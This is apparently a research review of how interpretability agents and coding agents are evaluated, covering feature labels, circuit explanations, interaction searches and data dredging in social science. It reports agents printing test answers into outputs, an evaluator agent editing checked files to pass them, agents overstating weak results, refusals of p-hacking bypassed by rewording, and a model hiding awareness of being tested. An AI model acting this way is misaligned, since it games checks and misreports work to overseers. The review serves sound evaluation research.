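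The human experts' labels scored 27 points below Delphi's on detection. Luck can't explain the gap, because Delphi wrote its labels in one attempt, without a search that could have overfitted. According to the human label for one feature, it responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". That label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%. The human label also covers "so far", so a competent reader should have been able to use it to identify nearly all the same passages. The low score suggests that the scoring model had trouble applying the longer description.

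On another feature, the human label scored 30.5%, although it had seemed accurate when the researchers tested it by hand. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so this one made the scoring model less accurate than guessing. Either the label was wrong or the scoring model misinterpreted it.

These examples favour the second reading, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the experts wrote their labels to meet the researchers' quality criteria, which the scorer does not measure, and those same criteria are the main basis for calling the human labels better. Second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated labels and scored every label, so it may be better at applying descriptions written in its own style.

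Scoring the labels again on fresh text would help show whether the script's lead over Delphi was luck. A label that won because it suited a particular set of passages would lose its advantage on new ones, while a label written in one attempt would score about the same on average. If the script's lead disappeared, it was luck. Parkhamchuk and Payne's post does not report such a test.

Testing the labels on new passages would not reveal errors by the scoring model. If the model misreads the longer label on the old passages, it will misread it on the new ones too, and the scores will again be close to 59% and 97.5%. New passages also would not reveal whether a label scores well because its wording happens to suit Claude Haiku 4.5. Using a different scoring model would expose this effect, but both models could misread a complicated label.

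A researcher can test the labels more directly by writing sentences that contain "to date" but not "so far", running them through Gemma and checking whether the feature activates. If it does, the human label is more complete, regardless of its score. The agent already had a tool for this kind of experiment. To test a label about what the model will write next, a researcher can amplify the feature and look at the output.

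### InterpAgent and the advantage of four extra attempts

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results from refinement. Their system, InterpAgent, has one part that finds features and another that explains them. The second part starts with a label written in a single attempt and revises it up to four times. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and records the feature's activity on each. It then ranks all the labels by their average position on seven metrics.

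The main result is how often a refined label ranked first. The last row below shows how often this would happen by chance if five labels were equally good.

| Model writing the labels | Features | Original label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Five equally good labels | – | 20% | 80% |

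Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats a single attempt, but the results for the two stronger models are almost exactly what chance would produce. Each original label competes with four revisions, so a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. With Claude, a revision won on 50 of 60 features, where chance would give about 48. On the layer where they tested Gemini most, the original label won 20.5% of the time and the four revisions won 24.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 20%, close to an even split. GPT-4o mini's original labels won far more than 20% of the time.

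The 80% figure is only a rough benchmark. Refined labels often resemble one another, so their scores may rise and fall together. The original would then win more than 20% of the time even if it were no better, so a result of 20% could reflect some real improvement. Runs that stopped before the fourth revision would also lower the benchmark. A fairer comparison would be to choose one refined label in advance, such as the last, and compare its average score with the original's on new passages.

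Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not describe holding any examples out of the refinement. The agent looks at a label's weakest metrics when it writes the next label, and the winning label is then chosen using the same metrics. The agent also writes new prompts during refinement, but it writes them to fit the label it is testing. If a feature responds to all French text and the label is "French cookery", the prompts about French cookery will activate it, and the label will seem more accurate than it is.

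The detection score is also very coarse. It uses five active and five inactive passages, so a single missed passage lowers it from 1.00 to 0.89. The fuzzing metric highlights one or two random words in each active passage and counts how often the scoring model accepts them as the cause of the activity. With a precise label, the scoring model should reject most random words, so this metric may favour vague labels.

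The best evidence for refinement is an example that readers can check. One feature was originally labeled as expressing knowledge and understanding of technology. All four revised labels instead described informal French, and the passages that activate the feature are in French. This shows that refinement can correct a bad label, but the win rates don't measure how often it does.

InterpAgent's feature search handles multiple comparisons more carefully. To find features for a language, it compares each feature's activity on prompts in that language with its activity on other prompts. It controls the false discovery rate across all features and requires a minimum effect size. This produced 8,353 candidates for five language families, and a language model then kept 69 of them.

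The surviving features were much more active on prompts from their own category than on random ones. The paper does not describe a separate set of prompts for this check. If the same prompts were used to select the features, the result was almost guaranteed, much as choosing the voxels with the highest correlations guarantees a high reported correlation.

Earlier work gives more independent support. Other researchers had manually identified four neurons that a small code-writing model uses to close quotation marks, and InterpAgent found two of them. It ranks neurons by their measured activity, so the match is unlikely to come from a language model recalling the published result. However, the prompts separated single from double quotation marks, which revealed what kind of difference to look for.

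Refining labels is cheap enough to do for a whole dictionary of features. With GPT-4o mini, it cost about 0.6 cents per feature, 34 times as much as a single attempt. At that price, refining the labels of the roughly 16,000 features in the dictionary that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied would cost about $100. Their agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

### Explanations that contained the test answers

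Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, kept a set of tests out of the agents' search. They studied prediction models for tables of data, not features inside a network, but they also had agents improve explanations for a language model to read. Claude Code and Codex repeatedly rewrote a program that makes predictions and prints a description of how it makes them. A second language model read only the description and answered questions about the program, such as what it would predict for a given input. The agents tried to raise both prediction accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly.

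The researchers wrote 200 tests, randomly chose 43 for the agents to use during the search, and kept the other 157 for the final evaluation. Some programs did well on the 43 tests and much worse on the rest, most noticeably those from Codex at its highest effort setting. The researchers read these programs and found that many printed the answers to the tests as part of their description, even though the instructions explicitly prohibited this.

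This is reward hacking, and here the held-out tests exposed it. It does not require a longer search with more rephrasing, because an agent that can read the questions can copy in the answers on its first attempt. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the tests behind an interface so that the agent never sees the questions or expected answers.

Most of the programs kept their advantage on the held-out tests. After the researchers excluded the suspicious group, scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.65. Removing the programs with the largest drops raises that figure, but the main comparison with 16 existing methods uses the held-out scores and does not depend on it. In one run, the programs also predicted well on 16 new datasets. Rescoring with two other language models gave similar results, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85, so the gains were not specific to one language model.

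Held-out tests do not ensure that a program's description matches how it makes predictions. In eight of the ten programs that the researchers examined closely, the agent had optimised the description separately from the predictions. One of them, HingeEBM, prints a simple slope for each variable but uses a more complicated formula to make predictions. The reader's answers count as correct if they fall within a numerical tolerance, so a simplified description can score well. That may be the right compromise for someone who wants a quick summary, but it could mislead someone looking for the unusual cases in which the program behaves differently from its description.

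### What depends on these descriptions

Anthropic has begun to use similar descriptions in safety work. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

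*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such method, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns the network's activity at a particular point into a written description. A second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding them for accurate reconstruction.

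This takes the logic of the labelling score much further, because training directly optimises the descriptions for what another model can do with them. Testing on new text would show whether the two models had only memorised their training examples, but not whether they use words as a human reader would understand them, since a private code would work equally well on new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or interpretable.

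They did find that the descriptions became more informative during training. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt and other interpretability techniques. Those checks are better evidence than a good reconstruction score because they do not depend on the two models' shared use of language.

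Labels also help researchers decide which parts of a network to use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons this way also tests their labels, because a neuron with a misleading label will probably perform badly as a detector.

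No such check covers the neurons or features that a search leaves out. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were mainly about the model's output, and found that every automated method mislabelled them. An auditor searching the labels for a feature that makes a model more likely to give dangerous instructions could miss it because its label describes only the preceding text.

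## Agents that explain how circuits work

A feature label describes when one part of a network is active. A circuit explanation also has to describe what each component contributes to a task and how the components work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to write such explanations, then examined whether the usual way of grading these agents works.

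The agent starts from a circuit that other researchers have already located. It receives 20 example prompts and studies one component at a time, using Claude Opus 4.1 and four tools. One tool shows how much an attention head draws on each earlier word. Another, the logit lens, turns a component's output directly into a prediction of the next word. The third performs activation patching, and the fourth lists the position of each word in a prompt. The agent then works in a loop:

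1. Read the results of the previous experiments.
2. State three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose experiments to test the hypotheses, often with newly written prompts.

The agent stops when it is ready to give a final description. In one example, it studied the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent found that one attention head in this circuit attends mainly to the person who is not giving. It then planned tests with other verbs, the names in reverse order, a third person, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and does not work for companies.

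Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components with similar roles. Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses of circuits containing 8 to 64 components. Two cover the indirect-object task above, in different models. The others cover comparing years, forming acronyms, recalling the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 read each of the agent's descriptions and matched it to a published one.

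The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. As a baseline, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked it for an explanation in a single pass. Both systems came fairly close to the published findings, and the agent was not consistently better than the baseline.

Haklay and colleagues still prefer the agent because it can test its ideas on new prompts, which the score does not reward. Their experiments do not show that this extra work produced better explanations, though the score is coarse. GPT-5 only had to choose among two to seven published groups, so the finding about companies did not count toward its score. In the year-comparison circuit, one published group contains only attention heads and the other only MLPs (layers that process each word position separately), so knowing each component's type is enough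 to reproduce the grouping.

### Why agreement with published findings is weak evidence

An agent can match a published analysis without learning anything from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, it named the heads and their roles from memory, putting at least 16 of the 18 in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

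This was easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which might have suggested it was working them out. One clue was that the single-pass system called a head a "name mover", the term used in the published analysis.

Claude could also guess how a circuit works. It said it did not know the published circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it outlined a broadly similar method: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, then retrieve the object. Almost any solution would need these steps, so a vague description of them could match the published account even if the agent had learned nothing about particular heads.

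Some of the published labels are doubtful too. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is still far above chance for a long passage, and the head may behave more consistently on the original task. The label is probably incomplete, but an agent that described the head more accurately could lose marks.

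The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Forty of its heads are labelled "value fetchers", which find the correct object and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half the examples, and one did so in just 2%. A head can contribute without giving the correct object the most attention, especially when 40 heads share the work, but a single description still does not fit all of them well.

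Researchers can reduce these problems by testing agents on networks built to contain circuits with known roles. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does this with partly artificial transformers, each trained to follow a known program. The variety of programs makes an agent less likely to recall the answers, and the programs provide a more reliable answer key than human judgement. But an agent that does well on these networks may do worse on ordinary ones, where components often have less distinct roles.

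### Scrambling the results

To find out whether Claude relied on memory for the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced its experimental results with scrambled ones. They mixed the two in this proportion:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0, the agent gets the real results. At α = 1, it gets only scrambled ones, such as the same attention values assigned to the wrong words. Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance. If Claude were ignoring its experiments and repeating the published answer from memory, its accuracy should hardly have changed.

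Accuracy barely fell when α was below 0.7. This could be a sign of memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to the correct name in a 15-word prompt. At α = 0.7, the name keeps about 26% from the real result, while a randomly chosen word gets about 60% from the scrambled one. If each prompt is scrambled differently, that random word keeps changing. Averaged over many prompts, the correct name gets about 30% of the attention and every other word about 5%, so a careful analyst could still find the pattern.

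The test also can't rule out that the agent relied on both memory and evidence. An agent that remembers the circuit may need only a hint from the data to reach the right answer, and may abandon that answer when the data clearly contradict it. Its accuracy would then fall at high noise levels, as it did here, but it might still do badly on an unpublished circuit.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

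Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-word predictions on 40 prompts, then averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

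They used these distances to score how well a system had grouped the heads. For each head, a is its average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all heads is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table shows the scores for five of the six tasks.

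| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | Single pass, mean | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
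| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the single-pass system averages −0.08, which is worse than the agent's 0.03. But its best run scores 0.21, which beats the agent's best run and matches the published grouping's score. Someone who reported only the best runs would conclude that the single-pass system is better.

Each system produced 15 groupings per task. If the single-pass scores follow a bell curve with a mean of about −0.08 and the paper's reported standard deviation of 0.13, the best of 15 independent runs should score about 0.15 on average. A best score of 0.21 is therefore not very surprising, and the expected score for the next run is still about −0.08.

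The winning grouping may still be a good one. The best of 15 random groupings would score only about −0.16, so luck in assigning heads to groups can't explain the winner's 0.21. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs, which is sensible if a fresh test follows. Researchers should recalculate the distances on new prompts, because part of the winner's score may be specific to the original 40. To claim that the system reliably finds good groupings, they also need to choose a grouping the same way from a new set of runs and score it on new prompts.

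The measure has weaknesses that new prompts would not fix. Two heads that do almost nothing on a task will seem interchangeable, even if their roles differ. Heads with the same role may seem different if they are in different layers, because they receive information in different forms. The score also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so a correct group scores just as well with a wrong explanation. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groupings, but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

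### Components that matter only together

The agent studies components one at a time, so it could miss heads that matter only in combination. Researchers can look for an interaction by removing two components separately and then together. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses this formula:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

If removing either head alone lowers a score by 1 point and removing both lowers it by 5, the interaction is 3, which suggests that each head can partly compensate for the loss of the other. If removing both lowers the score by only 1.2 points, the interaction is −0.8, and their contributions overlap. The study measured interactions between attention heads and selected parts of the MLP layers in several medical language models. It found one large interaction and does not interpret the smaller ones because nobody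 had replicated them.

That caution matters much more in a wide search. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If none of these combinations interacted, testing each one at the 0.05 threshold would still flag about 515 pairs and 24,000 triples.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) avoided searching most of this space by studying only ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. They still had to test all 1,024 subsets of those heads. Their method distinguished heads that back each other up from pairs that achieve more together.

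Aghilar and colleagues measured the interaction between each pair of heads under all 256 settings of the other eight and used the largest value. The largest of 256 noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true maximum, so they calculated how many samples would make every subset's score accurate at once. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of subsets, for the same reason as in a Bonferroni correction. Taking enough samples controls the noise from the random values that replace the removed activity, but it does not address the choice of prompts.

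They also showed how a search limited to pairs can fail. If the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on, no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the output. Common methods then report either no pairwise interactions or misleading ones.

### How SPEX and ProxySPEX narrow the search

For larger searches, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, developed for the words in a prompt, that doesn't test every combination separately. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" each sound negative but are positive together. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of these contain at most about five words.

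SPEX hides different sets of input words from the model and records the output each time. It chooses the sets so that the effects of many word combinations add up into a small number of totals. Because few combinations matter, many totals contain only one large effect. To find which combination produced it, SPEX changes the sets slightly and uses a technique for correcting errors in digital messages. For 100 words, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs to search about 79 million combinations of up to five words.

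In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that if a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it are likely to matter too. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words and trains a series of decision trees to predict the model's output, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees.

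These trees use the same kind of greedy splitting as AID, but ProxySPEX has two big advantages. First, it removes parts at random, so one part is unlikely to mask another, as correlated survey variables can in AID. Any real change in the output is also an effect of the removal, whereas a split in survey data doesn't establish a cause. Second, ProxySPEX uses cross-validation to choose settings such as the depth and number of trees, while AID used a fixed stopping threshold.

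Like AID, ProxySPEX still does poorly on effects that appear only in combination. Butler and colleagues simulated interactions among groups of five features in which no smaller group mattered, and the trees did badly. They argue that such cases are uncommon in language models. They tested this with SPEX, which doesn't assume that smaller combinations matter. On average, more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one feature from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. That is good evidence for the film reviews and captioned images they tested, but it may not apply to attention heads, because one head can compensate when another is removed.

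### Do the interactions hold up on new ablations?

Both teams tested their method's predictions on ablations (removals of parts of the input or model) that they had not used in the search. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 new random patterns of hidden words for each input, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000. The score is the share of the variation in the model's output that the method predicts.

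A high score supports the largest interactions more than the small ones. If a method predicts 90% of the variation across all possible ablations, its errors in estimating the separate effects add up to the other 10%. An interaction to which it attributes 20% of the variation must be at least partly real, because a completely false one would add an error of 20% by itself. An interaction with 1% could be entirely false. ProxySPEX typically keeps about 200 effects, so many of them must be small.

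Butler and colleagues used a different check when they applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They studied 96 heads from three layers at a time, and for each group they measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions after each of 5,000 random removals of heads. They used these results to choose which heads to keep, then tested the pruned models on 111 other questions. These models did better than those chosen by a method that ignored interactions between heads. They also did better than the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of heads, and picking the best of that many random sets is a plain example of dredging.

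This shows that ProxySPEX is useful for choosing heads to remove, but it doesn't confirm any particular interaction. Butler and colleagues also report that interactions within a layer become more important in later layers. They drew that conclusion from the fitted trees and did not test it directly on the 111 questions. A direct test would measure the interactions of the strongest pairs again on the new questions. Testing ten pairs, each with 50 random settings of the other heads, would need 2,000 model evaluations, which would take about an hour at the paper's speed of 1.7 seconds each.

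*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a direct test on words. GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with a synonym made little difference. SPEX attributed them to a combination of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. This is only one example, but it is good evidence because the search tested the effect of hiding words, and this test replaced them instead.

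Some questions don't require a search for interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for attention heads that individually matter for mathematics. Its method searched all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations, so the comparison does not show that interactions are unimportant. But a researcher who needs only a few influential heads can avoid searching thousands of pairs.

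### Checking the code as well as the report

An explanation can also fail because the agent's experiments don't support its report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check interpretability studies by reading and running their code. It performs three kinds of check:

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
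- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a new session can get the same results without seeing the original report.
- Generalisation: whether the findings also apply to another model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that the experts missed. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of ordinary coding errors. When Bai and colleagues prevented MechEvalAgent from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

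Some of the problems were serious. An agent studying the indirect-object circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. Another agent claimed that its circuit was important, but removing the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components. A third reported a score of 0.66 without disclosing that it came from only the first 20 examples. The score on the full dataset was 0.72, so the agent had probably taken a shortcut rather than picked the best result.

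MechEvalAgent also makes mistakes. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. They also ran each evaluation three times and recorded a problem if any run found one. If a single run wrongly failed 2% of the items, three independent runs combined this way would wrongly fail about 6%. The experts rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon, but these experts were three of the paper's authors. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an earlier version, Tan (2025) said that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

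MechEvalAgent is not designed to detect data dredging. Its checklist covers whether choices are justified and uncertainty is measured, but not how many circuits, prompts or metrics the agent tried. Rerunning the code on the same data would reproduce a lucky result, so the generalisation check offers more protection. In one study, an agent reported a neuron's score of 0.13 as if it applied to a whole set of language tasks, when it came from translation alone. A human expert noticed the error, but MechEvalAgent did not flag it.

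## Coding agents given a dataset and a hypothesis

The most direct measurements of whether general-purpose agents dredge come from social science. Researchers there can give an agent survey data that dozens of human teams have already analysed, or artificial data with no effect in it, and count how often it reports an effect. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists said they regularly used such agents.

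Some findings about agents given a fixed dataset may not carry over to experiments on AI models. A researcher who studies a network can test a lucky result on fresh data by writing new prompts or retraining the network with a new seed, whereas a survey from 2016 can't be rerun. But the search can also be larger. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that experiments on models add choices of prompt, model, temperature (how random the output is) and parsing method. Five prompts, four models, three temperatures and two parsing methods make 120 versions of one experiment.

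Agents may also be less careful in machine learning, where picking the highest score is ordinary practice. In social science, p-hacking is a well-known offence, and an agent may refuse if a user asks for it by name. Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent rephrased one label 45 times, though nobody had asked it to cheat.

### Direct requests and reworded ones

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, tested the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI on data from four papers with null results. They used eight prompts and ran each combination of paper, prompt and agent ten times, which makes 640 sessions. The outcome depended on the kind of request:

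- With a standard request, or one that only hinted at a preferred direction, estimates shifted modestly at most, according to Miao and colleagues.
- When a user asked for p-hacking outright, the agents refused.
- When a user reworded the request to sound legitimate, the refusals could be bypassed and the agents produced inflated estimates.

The default behaviour is reassuring, but with only ten sessions per combination, an agent that behaved well in all ten could still misbehave about a quarter of the time. The null results were also in existing papers, so an agent could have recalled them.

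Real users reword their requests too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another said that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Such requests occasionally worked, and in some sessions the agent itself recommended steps such as dropping unfavourable days.

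The seven-day request is a multiple-comparisons problem. If the treatment has no effect, testing four separate weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold. Testing all 22 overlapping seven-day windows in a four-week experiment raises that chance further. Fixed code computes every number and the model only chooses which procedures to run, so Meta's agent can't miscalculate or fabricate these results, but it can still dredge for them. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, late exclusions, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. Daley and colleagues don't say how often the audit finds these practices.

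An agent seems to have less room for data dredging when it is given a specific claim to test. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies, each with one stated claim to test. It produced usable estimates for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. Telling the model to look for support for the claim rather than test it sceptically changed the share of effect sizes that closely matched the originals by only 4 percentage points.

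That measures agreement with the published effect, which is not quite the same as resistance to dredging. The model had also read the paper. On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, its conclusions matched the original ones more often than theirs did (95% against 83%), and its effect sizes tracked the published ones much better. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that this may be because the model's analysis was anchored to the paper, not because it was more accurate.

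### Asking for something compelling

An agent can dredge data without being asked to p-hack if the user leaves the hypothesis open. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents they tested was 98%. An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the data would report a significant result about 5% of the time.

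These are the rates a researcher would get by running 15, 41 and 76 independent tests and reporting only the best result. The agents probably did not run exactly that many, because their tests overlapped and they could rule out some analyses by looking at a chart. The data were simulated, so the agents had no published finding to recall, and any significant result was a false positive.

Some agents tried to correct for multiple comparisons, but this did not make their p-values valid. An agent that looks through the data, picks the five most promising comparisons and corrects for five tests has not corrected for the comparisons it passed over. A p-value is also invalid if the agent runs only one test but would have chosen a different one had the data been different, a problem Gelman and Loken call forking paths. In a reanalysis of survey data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly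 tried to restrain its search, but it still chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant as when it was not.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured this by resetting the agent and running it again on subsamples of the data. They also ran the code for its original analysis on each subsample, to see where that analysis looked at least as favourable as it first had. They then calculated

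λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

If the results do not influence which analysis the agent chooses, λ is 1. Suppose that λ is 2 and the agent reports a p-value of 0.03. With no real effect, the analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower on 3% of datasets. Because λ is 2, the agent is twice as likely as usual to pick the analysis on those datasets, so they make up 6% of the cases in which it reports this analysis. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.06.

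In simulations, the method brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%. Its main advantage over a Bonferroni correction is that it needs no model of how the agent searches and no list of discarded analyses. However, it needs many extra runs, an agent that behaves consistently, and an accurate account of the analysis the agent chose. Behaviour also varied between agents. With data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

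### Agents with an assigned point of view

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* tested how much an agent's instructions matter when the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate are fixed. Four language models analysed three datasets. One covered red cards for light- and dark-skinned footballers, one came from a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and one was an American election survey with questions about television news. The agents worked under five personas:

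- a sceptic who suspects the hypothesis is false
- a neutral statistician
- an enthusiast who is already convinced
- an analyst told to search exhaustively for the most supportive defensible result, without correcting for the number of tests
- the same analyst, told to hide this aim in the report and to succeed by any means

The last persona's runs supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptic's, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. The sceptic and the enthusiast differed only modestly. So telling the agent to search affected the results far more than giving it an opinion about the answer, which fits the pattern in Asher and colleagues' sessions.

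A separate AI auditor read the transcript of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or other serious flaws. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 21 to 23% of runs by the first three personas and 53 to 57% by the two told to search. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, and the choice of model still mattered among the runs that passed. A journal reviewer would have a harder job, because reviewers normally see the report but not the transcript. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the four analysts, and it rejected a smaller share of its own runs (18%) than of any other model's. Sonnet may have made fewer mistakes, but the experiment can't rule out that it was lenient towards its own runs.

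Miao and colleagues found that giving agents an opinion could change their estimates. They gave each agent a paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, which human teams had already studied with the same survey. Among 42 human teams with a stated position, pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by an average of 0.028 in their estimates, or 2.8 percentage points in how much welfare support changes for each extra percentage point of immigrants. Agents given opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% as much by the paper's calculation.

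The gap in statistical significance, measured by average z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error), was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. On the data in which the researchers had broken the link, the gap in estimates was still 0.008, about two-fifths of its original size.

Each agent fitted its 100 models in ten rounds, reading the results of each round before starting the next, and then chose one model as its finding. Agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they explored, and widened further when they chose their final models. In one case, two agents saw nearly the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and added a control for them. Either response is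 defensible, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 final analyses they checked.

### A study in which beliefs made little difference

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026; also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*) used the same immigration question and got a different answer. The study ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. The agents' methods varied widely. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams, and no agent's model matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. Yet most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and agents and humans mostly agreed on the size of the effect.

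When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimate changed only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but with 20 runs, increases this small could be due to chance.

The two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues used only the one the agent picked out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared one belief with no belief, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. If opposing beliefs shift results by equal amounts in opposite directions, the first comparison would show about half the gap of the second.

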